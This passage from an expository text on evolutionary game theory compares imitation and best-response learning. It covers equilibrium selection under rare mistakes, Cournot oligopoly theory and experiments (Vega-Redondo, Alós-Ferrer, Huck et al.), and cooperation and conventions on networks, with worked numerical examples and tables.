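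Imitators who always copy the strategy with the highest average payoff also select equilibrium 2. They can't switch from strategy 3 to strategy 2 unless some agent already plays strategy 2, but one of the 34 mistakes can be a switch to strategy 2. With 33 agents playing strategy 1, one playing strategy 2 and 66 playing strategy 3, strategy 2 earns 6.02 and strategy 3 earns 6.00.

Ellison also stresses that change is faster when it can happen in steps. Moving directly from equilibrium 1 into the basin of equilibrium 3 takes 67 simultaneous mistakes. The population can instead make 12 mistakes, settle at equilibrium 2, and stay there until 41 more happen at once. With a mistake rate of ε, the wait is then of order 1/ε⁴¹ instead of 1/ε⁶⁷.

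Fudenberg and Imhof analyse copying processes in which at most one agent switches at a time and agents sometimes copy a worse strategy, as muddlers do. Their assumptions exclude best response, because best responders can adopt unused strategies. For a population of a given size, mistakes are so rare that the effects of one end before the next occurs, so all agents nearly always use the same strategy. Occasionally, one agent adopts another strategy by mistake, and that strategy either dies out or takes over.

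Between two strict equilibria, the probability that a new strategy takes over falls with population size N as e^(−kN). The rate k is the integral of the logarithm of the copying odds against the new strategy, from its first appearance to the threshold. For each equilibrium, Fudenberg and Imhof find the set of moves with the smallest total rate that leads to it from all the others, directly or in steps. The equilibrium with the lowest total is selected.

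In the game above, suppose that agents imitate success, copying another person with a probability proportional to that person's payoff plus 1. The resistance, which measures how unlikely a move is, is 0.008 from equilibrium 1 to 2, 0.050 from 2 to 3 and 0.108 from 3 to 2. The lowest total resistance for connecting the other equilibria to equilibrium 3 is 0.057, through moves from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. The lowest total is 0.115 for equilibrium 2 and 0.61 for equilibrium 1 (totals are calculated from unrounded values). This copying process therefore selects equilibrium 3, while best response with uniform mistakes and copying the highest average payoff both select equilibrium 2.

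The rules differ because strategy 1 can no longer help strategy 2 replace strategy 3. For it to help, many agents must play strategy 1 while some play strategy 2 and others still play strategy 3. In Fudenberg and Imhof's limit, at most two strategies are present at once, and strategy 3 does well against each of the others separately.

Their main application is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents can always cooperate, always defect, or use one of two strategies that cooperate depending on what happened before, including tit-for-tat. If the number of rounds is finite, very large populations defect nearly all the time. But if there are enough rounds, populations of moderate size mostly use the conditional strategies. For example, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0.5. With 100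 rounds, tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection once about 0.25% of the population uses it. In a population of 100, two agents are enough, and after one adopts tit-for-tat by mistake, chance copying can easily produce the second. In a population of a million, chance copying would have to produce about 2,500 such agents while tit-for-tat was still earning less than defection.

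## Imitation and best response among competing firms

When a few firms share a market, each firm's output affects the price they all receive. A firm that changes its output therefore changes its rivals' profits as well as its own, whereas one agent in a large population has almost no effect on the others. Because of this effect on rivals, imitation and best response can lead to different outcomes even in a game with only one Nash equilibrium.

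In the earlier example of Cournot competition, three firms choose how much of the same good to produce. Suppose they have the same constant unit cost and the margin (price minus unit cost) is 12 minus total output. Each firm earns its output times the margin. Best responders who don't always revise at the same moment reach the Nash equilibrium, where each firm produces 3 and earns 9.

Economists compare this equilibrium with two other outcomes. In the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome, the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. In the collusive outcome, the firms' joint profit is as high as possible.

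| Outcome | Output of each firm | Margin | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Competitive | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If all three firms produce 3 and one of them switches to 4, the margin falls to 2, so this firm earns 8 and its rivals earn 6 each. The switch lowers the firm's own profit but lowers each rival's profit by more, so it becomes the most profitable firm in the market. Rivals that imitate the most profitable firm then also switch to 4, which reduces every firm's profit to zero.

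If only one imitating firm cuts its output from 4 back to 3, it doesn't stay there. The cut raises the margin to 1, so the firm earns 3 while its rivals earn 4. It then copies its rivals and returns to an output of 4, although it earned nothing when every firm produced 4.

All the firms earn the same margin per unit, so the largest producer earns the most when the margin is positive and the smallest loses the least when it is negative. Copying the most profitable firm therefore raises output when the price is above unit cost and lowers it when the price is below.

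### Vega-Redondo's theorem

In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) proved that this kind of imitation leads to the competitive outcome. In the model, any number of identical firms choose from a finite list of outputs that includes the competitive one. In each period, every firm has some chance of revising its output. A firm that revises usually copies an output that earned the highest profit in the previous period, but with a small probability it picks one at random. As these random choices become rarer, the share of time in which all firms produce the competitive output approaches one.

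The proof depends on an inequality. Let x* be the competitive output and P* the price when every firm produces it. By definition, no output is more profitable than x* at the price P*. Suppose that some firms produce x* while the others produce a different amount x, and that the resulting price is p. If C(x) is the cost of producing x, a firm that produces x* earns more than one that produces x by

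[P*x* − C(x*)] − [P*x − C(x)] + (P* − p)(x − x*).

The difference between the two square brackets can't be negative, by the definition of x*. The last product is positive because its two factors have the same sign. Both are positive if x is above x*, since total output is then above the competitive level and p is below P*, and both are negative if x is below x*. Firms that produce the competitive output therefore earn more than the others, however many there are of each.

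The rest of the proof counts the mistakes needed to reach or leave the competitive outcome, in which every firm produces x*. Without mistakes, the firms eventually all produce the same amount, because at some point they all copy the same leader and then have nothing else to copy. From any such state, one mistake is enough to reach the competitive outcome, because a firm that switches to x* by chance earns more than its rivals and still does when only some of them have copied it. Leaving the competitive outcome takes more than one mistake, because a single deviant earns less than the firms that still produce x*. In Ellison's terms, the competitive outcome has a coradius of one and a radius of at least two, so when mistakes are rare, the firms spend almost all their time there in the long run.

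Since one mistake is enough, the wait is much shorter than in coordination games where a large part of the population has to make mistakes at once. The outcomes under the two rules get closer as the number of firms grows. In the example, total output at the competitive outcome is 12 however many firms there are, while at the Nash equilibrium it is 9 with three firms and 11.88 with a hundred.

Imitation benefits customers at the firms' expense. When total output rises from 9 to 12, the three firms together lose 27 in profit. Buyers gain 31.5, measured by the increase in the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay.

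### Doing better than before and doing better than others

Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, distinguishes two comparisons that a firm can make after changing its output. It can compare its current profit with its profit before the change (the absolute comparison) or with its rivals' current profits (the relative comparison). In the example with three firms, the same change can look better by one comparison and worse by the other.

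| Change by one firm | Its profit before | Its profit after | Each rival's profit after | Better than before? | Better than rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 3 | 12 | 15 | 10 | yes | yes |
| From 3 to 4 | 9 | 8 | 6 | no | yes |
| From 4 to 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | yes | no |
| From 5 to 4 | −15 | −8 | −10 | yes | yes |

At the Nash equilibrium, no firm can increase its own profit by changing its output alone, whereas at the competitive outcome, no firm can get ahead of its rivals by doing so. Economists call it spite when a firm lowers its own profit but lowers its rivals' profits more. Imitators can do this without wanting to harm anyone, because they copy the most profitable firm's output without taking into account that it lowered everyone else's profit.

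Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, trace the different predictions of imitation models to different assumptions about what agents observe. Suppose that firms observe only firms in other, identical markets. A firm that raises its output from 3 to 4 earns 8, while firms in markets where everyone produces 3 earn 9, so they have no reason to copy it. A firm that cuts its output from 4 to 3 earns 3, while firms in markets where everyone produces 4 earn nothing, so they copy it. Imitation across markets therefore favours the Nash equilibrium, because a firm's change in output doesn't affect the profits of the firms that observe it.

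### Other games in which payoffs depend on a total

*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends Vega-Redondo's theorem to games in which a player's payoff depends on their own action and a total of everyone's actions. The main condition is that a player who prefers an action to a lower one at some total also prefers it at any smaller total. The counterpart of competitive output in these games is the "aggregate-taking" action, the best choice for a player who ignores their own effect on the total. If there is exactly one outcome in which everyone takes such an action, imitation with rare mistakes selects it.

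One of Schipper's examples is a shared resource, such as a fishery. Suppose three users share it, and each unit of effort spent fishing earns a return that exceeds what it would earn elsewhere by 12 minus the total effort. The payoffs are then the same as in the Cournot example, apart from a constant. Best responders put in 3 units each and gain 9 each. Imitators put in 4 units each, so fishing earns them no more than the alternative.

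Another example is a contest in which two people spend money to win a prize worth 100, and each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to the square root of their spending. At the Nash equilibrium, each spends 12.5 and has an expected gain of 37.5. Imitators each spend 25 and have an expected gain of only 25. If one contestant alone increases spending from 12.5 to 25, that contestant has an expected gain of 33.6 and the other 28.9, so the higher spending looks more successful.

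Schipper's condition also covers firms that sell imperfect substitutes and firms that set prices for complementary goods.

### Firms that remember past profits

In Vega-Redondo's model, firms forget what they earned before the latest period. Alós-Ferrer argues that this would be reasonable for animals that live for one period and leave offspring, but less so for firms, which survive and presumably try to learn. A firm that can't remember its earlier profit can't tell that a change was a mistake.

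In Alós-Ferrer's model, firms remember at least one earlier period and copy the output with the highest profit in memory. They still can't calculate a best response. Under standard assumptions about demand and costs, and if the possible outputs are close enough together, rare mistakes no longer select a single outcome. Every state in which all firms produce the same amount, from the Nash output to the competitive output inclusive, is stochastically stable.

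In the three-firm example, if all firms produce 3 and one tries 4, it earns 8. This is more than its rivals earn but less than the 9 that all firms remember earning from 3, so the firms go back to 3. If all produce 4 and one tries 3, it earns 3, which is more than it earned before but less than the 4 its rivals now earn, so it goes back to 4. A single mistake therefore has no lasting effect when all firms produce 3, 4 or any common output in between. Outside this range, a firm that moves towards it by mistake earns more than its rivals and more than it did before, so the mistake succeeds. This happens when a firm moves from 2 to 3 or from 5 to 4.

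Two mistakes can move the firms from producing 3 each to producing 4 each. If one firm switches to 4 and another to 2, total output stays at 9 and the margin stays at 3. The firm producing 4 then earns 12, which is more than any profit the firms remember, so they all copy it.

Two mistakes can also move the firms away from 4. Suppose one firm shuts down while another raises its output to 5. The margin rises to 3, the firm producing 5 earns 15, and the firm still producing 4 earns 12. All three then produce 5 and lose 15 each, and after another period they no longer remember the earlier profits. If one now cuts its output to 3, it loses 3 while its rivals lose 5, so they copy it and the market returns to the Nash equilibrium. The competitive outcome is no harder to leave than the others in the range, so mistake counting doesn't favour it.

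Alós-Ferrer cautiously suggests that these transitions may describe how such a market would behave. Output would rise gradually until a firm raised it too far, then drop sharply before starting to rise again.

The result depends on memory lasting longer than the pauses between revisions. Alós-Ferrer leaves out Vega-Redondo's assumption that firms sometimes keep their output unchanged. With that assumption, firms could by chance all keep the same outputs until they had forgotten the old profits, and they would again decide what to copy by relative comparisons. The range is also narrow when there are many firms, because the Nash and competitive outputs are then close together.

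### A small difference in costs

Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, show that Vega-Redondo's result is also sensitive to differences between firms. They assume linear demand and give one firm a slightly lower fixed cost. Because fixed costs don't depend on output, this firm's best response stays the same, but it can now earn the highest profit without having chosen the most successful output.

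In the three-firm example, suppose one firm's fixed cost is 0.01 lower than the others' and everyone produces 4. If the favoured firm reduces its output by a small amount δ, the margin rises from 0 to δ. The firm then earns δ(4 − δ) + 0.01, while its rivals earn 4δ. It still earns more than they do if δ² is less than 0.01, so they copy any reduction smaller than 0.1.

At lower outputs, the margin is larger, so the favoured firm has to take smaller steps to stay ahead. With steps of 0.001 and one mistake per step, it can lead the market down to about 0.67 units per firm. It can lead the market above the competitive output in the same way. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that for any difference in fixed costs, however small, every state in which all firms produce the same amount is stochastically stable if the possible outputs are close enough together.

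This theorem shows only that the firms spend some of their time in each of these states in the long run, and the shares may be very unequal. Moving from 4 to 0.67 takes more than 3,000 steps, but one mistake by the favoured firm can return the market to 4 from any of these states.

Apesteguia and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice by running an experiment with groups of three people over 60 periods. The price was 120 minus total output, and production cost nothing. Each person chose an output from 20 (the collusive level) to 40 (the competitive level), with the Nash output at 30. Subjects didn't know how their choices determined their payoffs, but after each period they saw everyone's choice and payoff.

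In eight of the fifteen groups, one person received a bonus of 50 points per period, which has the same effect as a lower fixed cost. In simulations of imitators who chose at random 10% or 20% of the time, this bonus raised average profits by more than 35%, not counting the bonus itself. It had no such effect on the human subjects, whose average output was 34.1 without the bonus and 34.7 with it. In both cases, their average profits were about 40% below the Nash level and their most common choice was 40.

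The averages are closer to the Nash output than to the competitive output, but nobody could choose more than 40, so variation around the competitive output could only lower the average. People choosing at random would have averaged about 30. The experiment is therefore good evidence that subjects moved toward competition despite a small cost difference, but it doesn't show that they all used Vega-Redondo's rule. In the published version, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) propose a mixture of imitation and other kinds of learning, which explains the behaviour fairly well.

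### What feedback about rivals does to output

If imitation makes markets more competitive, output should rise when firms can see how much each rival produces and earns. Huck, Normann and Oechssler tested this in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1997, published 1999) with 120 subjects in groups of four. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1. Total output would be 49.5 under collusion, 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 at the competitive outcome. The groups played for 40 periods, and in each period after the first, each subject could change output with probability two-thirds.

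Huck and colleagues varied what subjects knew about the market and about their rivals, with six groups in each treatment. Subjects who knew demand and costs also had a calculator that could find the best response to any total output by the other firms.

| Knowledge of the market | Feedback about rivals | Average total output, last 35 periods | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
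| Demand and costs | Total output only | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs | Each rival's output and profit | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| General features only | Each rival's output and profit | 105.1 | 96.4 |
| None | None | 102.1 | 93.6 |
| None | Each rival's output and profit | 146.7 | 138.9 |

The first two rows give the cleanest test because they differ only in the feedback about rivals. Subjects in both treatments could calculate a best response, so information about individual rivals should not have affected best responders. But it raised average total output from 84.3 to 90.7, a statistically significant increase. At these outputs, the four firms' combined profit would fall from about 1,240 to 750.

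The other rows are harder to interpret. Subjects who knew nothing about the market or their rivals couldn't imitate anyone, yet they also produced close to the competitive output. They started with very high outputs because they couldn't tell what was reasonable, then gradually reduced them. High output alone is therefore weak evidence of imitation. In the treatment with no market information but full feedback about rivals, subjects lost money in nearly every period, and Huck and colleagues suspect that some of them didn't understand the situation. More information about the market significantly reduced output in all three comparisons.

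*Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans, 2002) compares three rules in markets with three firms. In theory, copying the most successful firm leads to the competitive outcome, and learning from beliefs about rivals' outputs leads to the Nash equilibrium. The third rule, which leads to collusion, is to follow the "exemplary" firm, whose output would be the most profitable if every firm chose it. If three firms in the earlier example produce 2, 3 and 4, the firm producing 4 earns the most, but the exemplary firm is the one producing 2. Offerman and colleagues designed three kinds of feedback to encourage the three rules, and the outcomes largely matched their predictions.

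These results have implications for competition policy. In *Does Information about Competitors' Actions Increase or Decrease Competition in Experimental Oligopoly Markets?*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) found that markets were more competitive when firms received data on each rival's actions and profits than when they received only averages of their rivals' actions. A common concern, however, is that firms can collude more easily if they can observe one another, because they can detect anyone who breaks an agreement. They report that authorities such as the European Commission have often allowed trade associations to publish only aggregate data for this reason.

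### From competition to collusion

Most of these experiments lasted about 40 to 60 periods. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) extended the game to 1,200 periods of four seconds each. The 72 subjects played in markets of two or three firms, with new rivals after every 400 periods. As in the experiment with the bonus, subjects didn't know how payoffs depended on outputs but saw everyone's outputs and profits.

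Output rose quickly at first. After 25 periods it was closer to the competitive level than to the Nash level, as in earlier experiments. But it then fell, and in markets with two firms it kept falling past the Nash level. In the last 400 periods, the median output in these markets was 0.28, close to the collusive output of 0.1. The median profit was 68.5, up from 23.7 in the first 50 periods.

In a comment published in 2016, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the experiment with linear demand. They ran six markets with two firms and six with four. They kept each group together for all 1,200 periods, which should have made collusion easier.

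| Experiment and number of firms | Collusive output | Nash output | Competitive output | Output in periods 1–50 | Output in periods 801–1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues, two | 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 4.54 | 0.28 |
| Friedman and colleagues, three | 0.1 | 2.67 | 4 | 3.46 | 2.08 |
| Oechssler and colleagues, two | 24.75 | 33 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 29.3 |
| Oechssler and colleagues, four | 12.4 | 19.8 | 24.75 | 29.1 | 22.2 |

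All outputs in the table are per firm. The last two columns show medians for Friedman and colleagues and means for Oechssler and colleagues.

The groups behind this average differed widely. In the repeated experiment, three of the six markets with two firms sustained collusion, while the other three settled near the Nash equilibrium. With four firms, output fell for about 600 periods and then stopped falling. Three of these markets stayed near the competitive outcome, and none colluded permanently.

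Friedman and colleagues attribute the later fall in output to subjects switching from copying the most profitable firm to matching the average output of their rivals. Matching can support collusion because when one firm expands, the others soon expand too. In the three-firm example, a firm that raises its output from 2 to 3 at first earns 15 instead of 12, but only 9 once both rivals match it. Subjects could discover this without knowing their best responses, and Friedman and colleagues found no sign that they ever learned them. Theorists have also begun to model firms that can change their rule. In *Evolving Rules*, Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) find that both the Nash equilibrium and the competitive outcome can then persist in the long run.

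The evidence that feedback about rivals increases competition therefore comes from relatively short experiments. Neither of the long experiments included a treatment without this feedback, so they don't show whether the feedback helps or hinders collusion once firms have had hundreds of periods to learn.

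## Neighbours on a network

Imitation lowers everyone's profit among competing firms, but on a network it can raise payoffs. A cooperator surrounded by other cooperators earns a lot, so its neighbours may copy it even if they would each earn more by defecting.

In these models, each agent plays a game with its neighbours, uses the same strategy against all of them, and adds up the payoffs. Each agent therefore responds to its own neighbourhood rather than to one population state. Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, point out that imitation can require more information than best response. A best responder needs to know only the payoff table and its neighbours' strategies, whereas an imitator needs to know its neighbours' payoffs, which depend on what their own neighbours are doing. Imitation requires less information only if agents can observe payoffs directly.

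### A block of cooperators on a ring

Suppose agents sit in a ring and each plays with the agent on either side. A cooperator loses 0.4 in total and adds 1 to the payoff of each of its two neighbours, while a defector does neither. An agent's payoff is 0.4 higher if it defects, whatever its neighbours do, so a best responder always defects.

In 1998 Ilan Eshel, Larry Samuelson and Avner Shaked analysed imitators in this setting. Each agent adopts the strategy that earns more on average among itself and its two neighbours. The following payoffs arise where a block of at least three cooperators meets a long block of defectors.

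| | Cooperator one place inside | Cooperator at the border | Defector at the border | Defector one place inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

The cooperator at the border sees cooperators earning 1.1 on average and a defector earning 1, so it keeps cooperating. The defector at the border sees a cooperator earning 0.6 and defectors earning 0.5 on average, so it starts to cooperate. On a ring of nine agents with three adjacent cooperators, the block grows to five and then to seven. The last two defectors don't switch, because each sees defectors earning 1 on average and a cooperator earning 0.6.

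Defection can't spread far among cooperators. A lone defector earns 2, so its neighbours copy it. But the defector in the middle then earns nothing, which lowers the average for defectors, and the two on the outside go back to cooperating. Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked found that when agents make rare mistakes, at least 60% of them cooperate in the long run. A block of cooperators needs three members to survive, and defectors end up in groups of about two.

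This result depends on how agents copy. The table applies four rules to the same border.

| Rule | Cooperator at the border | Defector at the border | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | defects | defects | disappears |
| Copy one random neighbour in proportion to how much more it earns | sometimes defects | defects | disappears |
| Copy the highest earner in view | cooperates | defects | survives but doesn't spread |
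| Copy the strategy with the higher average payoff in view | cooperates | cooperates | spreads |

Under the random-neighbour rule, the cooperator at the border keeps its strategy when it sees a successful cooperator, because both already cooperate. It can change only when it sees the defector, who earns more than it does. Cooperation survives only if the agent compares the success of the cooperator on one side with that of the defector on the other.

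### Cooperation on lattices

Martin Nowak and Robert May started this line of research in 1992 with agents on a square lattice, a grid in which each agent plays with those around it. Each agent copied whichever of itself and its neighbours had the highest payoff. Two cooperators each received 1, a defector received T against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero.

Suppose T = 1.5, each agent has eight neighbours, and a straight border separates a large area of cooperators from one of defectors. A cooperator at the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while one further inside earns 8. A defector at the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 4.5. The defectors at the border therefore copy the cooperators, and the cooperators at the border copy the ones behind them, so cooperation advances. A lone defector among cooperators earns 12, and all eight neighbours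 copy it. The defectors then stop spreading, because none of them earns more than 7.5 and every cooperator next to them has a cooperating neighbour who earns 8.

Nowak and May studied a version in which agents also play against themselves. For T between 1.8 and 2, they found patterns that never settled, with cooperators making up about 32% of the population. In a well-mixed population, where everyone plays everyone, defection would take over.

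Many researchers concluded that networks promote cooperation in general. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, summarise simulations that limit this claim. They keep the payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and vary T from 0 to 2. They also vary S, the payoff to a cooperator who meets a defector, from −1 to 1. This range covers four kinds of game:

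| | S below 0 | S above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| T below 1 | Stag hunt | Harmony (cooperation is dominant) |
| T above 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift, another name for hawk-dove |

When agents copy a random neighbour with a probability proportional to the payoff difference, a lattice where each agent has eight neighbours increases cooperation in stag hunts but reduces it in snowdrift games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation increases substantially only if agents copy the highest earner and the network is clustered, meaning that an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of one another. Random networks with the same number of links per agent have much less effect.

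### Best response on many networks

Roca and colleagues then repeated the simulations with myopic best response on lattices, random networks, small-world networks and scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many links. In most runs, each agent revised with probability 0.1 per round. When half the agents cooperated at the start, the final share of cooperators was practically the same on every network as in a well-mixed population. The results did not change when agents revised one at a time or with probability 0.01.

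This result resolves an earlier disagreement about snowdrift games. Hauert and Doebeli, using proportional copying, had reported in 2004 that a lattice reduces cooperation in these games. A year later, Sysi-Aho and colleagues used best response and found that cooperation could persist on the same lattice even when it required a large sacrifice. Roca and colleagues found that, averaged over all snowdrift games, best response produces as much cooperation on the lattice as in a well-mixed population. The share of cooperators changes in steps as payoffs vary, because each agent responds to a whole number of cooperators among its eight neighbours.

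Coordination games on lattices are the exception, but only when the starting shares are unequal. In a well-mixed stag hunt, best responders cooperate if the initial share of cooperators is above the game's threshold. On lattices with four or six neighbours, starting with one third cooperators led to the same results as starting with half. The table shows what fraction of the stag hunts in this range lead to cooperation.

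| Initial share of cooperators | Well-mixed population | Lattice with four or six neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/4 | about 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | about 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 3/4 | about 1/2 |

A lattice therefore helps cooperation when cooperators start out rare and hinders it when they start out common. In both cases, the lattice favours the risk-dominant equilibrium.

To explain this, Roca and colleagues followed the borders between clusters. One of their examples has eight neighbours per agent, S = −0.6 and T = 0.2. The threshold is 43%, so a well-mixed population that starts with one third cooperators would end up defecting. On the lattice, isolated cooperators soon disappear, but some clusters of cooperators survive the first rounds.

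At a straight border, a defector has three cooperating and five defecting neighbours. It would earn 3 − 5 × 0.6 = 0 by cooperating and earns 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 by defecting, so it doesn't switch. A cooperator at the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 3.2, compared with 1 from defecting, so it doesn't switch either. But if the border has a kink, where one row of cooperators extends a place further than the next row, the defector in the corner has four neighbours of each kind. It would earn 1.6 by cooperating and earns only 0.8 by defecting, so it switches. This moves the kink along by one place, where the next defector faces the same payoffs, so the whole row eventually switches.

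An agent at a kink has as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones, so it adopts the risk-dominant strategy. This explains why the initial share stops mattering once a few clusters have formed. With four neighbours, diagonal borders move under the same condition as kinks, so clusters rarely get stuck. With eight neighbours, straight and diagonal borders can both stop moving, and some simulations ended with a mixture of cooperators and defectors, though this was rarer on larger lattices.

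On random and scale-free networks, unequal starting shares had a weaker effect in the same direction. Roca and colleagues explain this only tentatively. They also argue that if the network hardly affects best responders, studies of imitation may reveal little about real economic agents, who presumably behave more like best responders. That inference assumes real agents know their payoffs and use them to choose a best response, which the simulations can't test.

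### How conventions spread

Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 how quickly best responders on a ring can reach the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the earlier stag hunt, now counted per partner, hare always pays 2, while stag pays 3 if the partner also hunts stag and nothing otherwise. On a ring where each agent has two neighbours, an agent with one neighbour hunting stag and the other hunting hare earns 3 from stag and 4 from hare, so it hunts hare if even one neighbour does.

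If everybody on a ring hunts stag and two adjacent agents switch to hare by mistake, each gives the other a reason to keep hunting hare. Their outer neighbours then switch too, and hare hunting spreads around the ring. With 100 agents and a mistake rate of 0.01, some adjacent pair makes this mistake about once in a hundred periods. In a well-mixed population of the same size, 34 agents would have to make the mistake in the same period to start the shift to hare. Local interaction therefore removes the main practical objection to predictions based on rare mistakes, which is that the predicted change would take extremely long to happen.

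Imitation can reverse the direction of change in the same game. Suppose agents copy the highest earner they can see. A hare hunter earns 4, a stag hunter with one stag-hunting neighbour earns 3, and a stag hunter with two earns 6. If agents see only the neighbours they play with, the border between a block of stag hunters and a block of hare hunters doesn't move. The last hare hunter keeps hunting hare because the stag hunter next to it earns only 3, and the last stag hunter keeps hunting stag because its stag-hunting neighbour earns 6.

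If agents can see two places in each direction, the last hare hunter also sees the stag hunter who earns 6, and switches. Three adjacent stag hunters are then enough to convert the whole ring. Going back to hare takes at least 34 mistakes among 100 agents, because any three adjacent stag hunters who remain can convert the ring again.

| Rule on the ring | What happens at the border | Mistakes needed to leave all-stag | Mistakes needed to leave all-hare for all-stag |
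|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | hare advances | 2 adjacent | nearly everyone |
| Imitation, agents see two places each way | stag advances | at least 34 of 100 | 3 adjacent |

Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Simon Weidenholzer argued in *Contagion and Efficiency* (2008) that when imitators see beyond the agents they play with, a payoff-dominant convention can spread from a small group, just as a risk-dominant one does under best response. Imitators need the wider view because agents at the edge of an efficient group do badly, which gives anyone who sees only them little reason to copy their strategy. The extra information makes no difference to best responders, who consider only what their own partners do.

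Real social networks are less regular than rings. In *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2018) simulated best responders on networks of about a thousand agents, including one that linked 1,024 scientists who had written papers together. Social networks contain communities, groups with many internal links and few links to outsiders. When two conventions had equal payoffs, populations on scale-free networks often adopted a single convention, but populations on social networks remained divided. Even when one convention had a payoff of 0.55 and the other 0.45, the worse one survived in some communities, and in one run on the scientists' network about 16% of agents still used it.

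This is consistent with the finding that the network hardly affects best responders, because Roca and colleagues measured the overall share of cooperators, which can stay similar while the network changes which players cooperate. Tomassini and Pestelacci also found that when the two conventions differed only in the payoff for matching, a mistake rate of 2% was usually enough for the better one to take over.

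Xia and colleagues show how many divided outcomes a network can have. Suppose that ten hubs form a chain and that each hub is also linked to three outer agents, or four at the ends of the chain, who have no other links. If everyone wants to match the majority of their neighbours, each outer agent follows its hub, and a hub's outer agents outnumber its neighbours in the chain. Every hub can therefore keep either convention, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equilibria. In a simple chain without outer agents, only the two uniform states are equilibria if the payoffs from the two conventions differ even slightly.

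### When neighbours want to differ

Copying works badly when agents benefit from doing the opposite of their neighbours. *Evolutionary network games* (Cimini, 2017) compares the two rules in the best-shot game. An agent receives 1 if it or any neighbour contributes, minus c if it contributes itself, where c is between 0 and 1. For example, a household might buy a tool that its neighbours can borrow. At a Nash equilibrium, every non-contributor has a contributing neighbour, and no contributor does.

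Suppose that agents copy a random neighbour with a probability equal to the difference in payoff. A contributor always earns 1 − c. A neighbour who doesn't contribute earns 1, since it benefits from that contributor. Whenever two neighbours use different strategies, the one who doesn't contribute therefore earns c more. If agents revise at rate q and a share ρ contributes, Cimini's approximation, which treats every agent's neighbours as a random sample of the population, gives

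ρ̇ = −qcρ(1 − ρ).

Unless everyone contributes at the start, contributions disappear and all agents earn nothing, although any of them could earn 1 − c by contributing. This state is not a Nash equilibrium, but imitators can't leave it. Cimini finds the same outcome when some agents have many more links than others, so the failure comes from the imitation rule rather than the shape of the network.

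A best responder contributes only if none of its neighbours does. On a random network with k links per agent on average, this happens with a probability of about e^(−kρ), so

ρ̇ = q(e^(−kρ) − ρ).

With four links per agent, the share of agents who contribute settles at about 30%, and with ten links at about 17%. If c is 0.5 and 30% contribute at a Nash equilibrium, the average payoff is 0.85. This is more than the 0.5 that agents would earn if everyone contributed, because at the equilibrium most agents benefit from a neighbour's contribution without making their own.

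In Cimini's coordination game, an agent that contributes earns more if its neighbours contribute too. Imitation leads to Nash equilibria in this game when agents have similar numbers of links. Everyone ends up contributing if the initial share of contributors is high enough, and otherwise nobody does. Best responders behave similarly, but they can also settle where only some agents contribute.

### Whether agents settle down

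Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, prove that best responders on any network reach an equilibrium with probability one if all of them want to match their neighbours or all want to differ. The result holds even if agents have different thresholds for switching and some revise at the same time.

In the simplest case, agents revise one at a time and each wants to do what most of its neighbours do. Call a link matched if the agents at its two ends use the same strategy. Every switch increases the number of matched links, because the agent had matched a minority of its neighbours and now matches a majority. A network of 100 agents with four neighbours each has 200 links, so there can be at most 200 switches. If agents want to differ from their neighbours, every switch increases the number of unmatched links,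 so the same limit applies.

Hasheminejad and Ramazi (2023), in *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics*, report a guarantee that imitators who copy the highest earner will settle, but only for coordination games in which an agent also earns more when a neighbour switches to the agent's own strategy. The stag hunt with S = −0.6 and T = 0.2 fails this extra condition, because a defector earns 0.2 against a cooperator and 0 against another defector. Imitators may still settle in that game, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't cover networks that contain both imitators and best responders.

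Imitators can fail to settle even in a group of just five agents who all play one another. In the earlier hawk-dove game, a hawk earns 2 against a dove and −1 against another hawk, while a dove earns 1 against another dove and 0 against a hawk.

| | Three hawks, two doves | Four hawks, one dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each hawk | 2 | −1 |
| Payoff to each dove | 1 | 0 |
| An imitator who revises | a dove becomes a hawk | a hawk becomes a dove |

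Imitators who revise one at a time move back and forth between these two states forever. Best responders stay at three hawks. A dove who switched would face three hawks and one dove and earn −1, less than it earns now. A hawk who switched would still earn 2. The imitator sees that hawks earn more but overlooks that its own switch would add another hawk.

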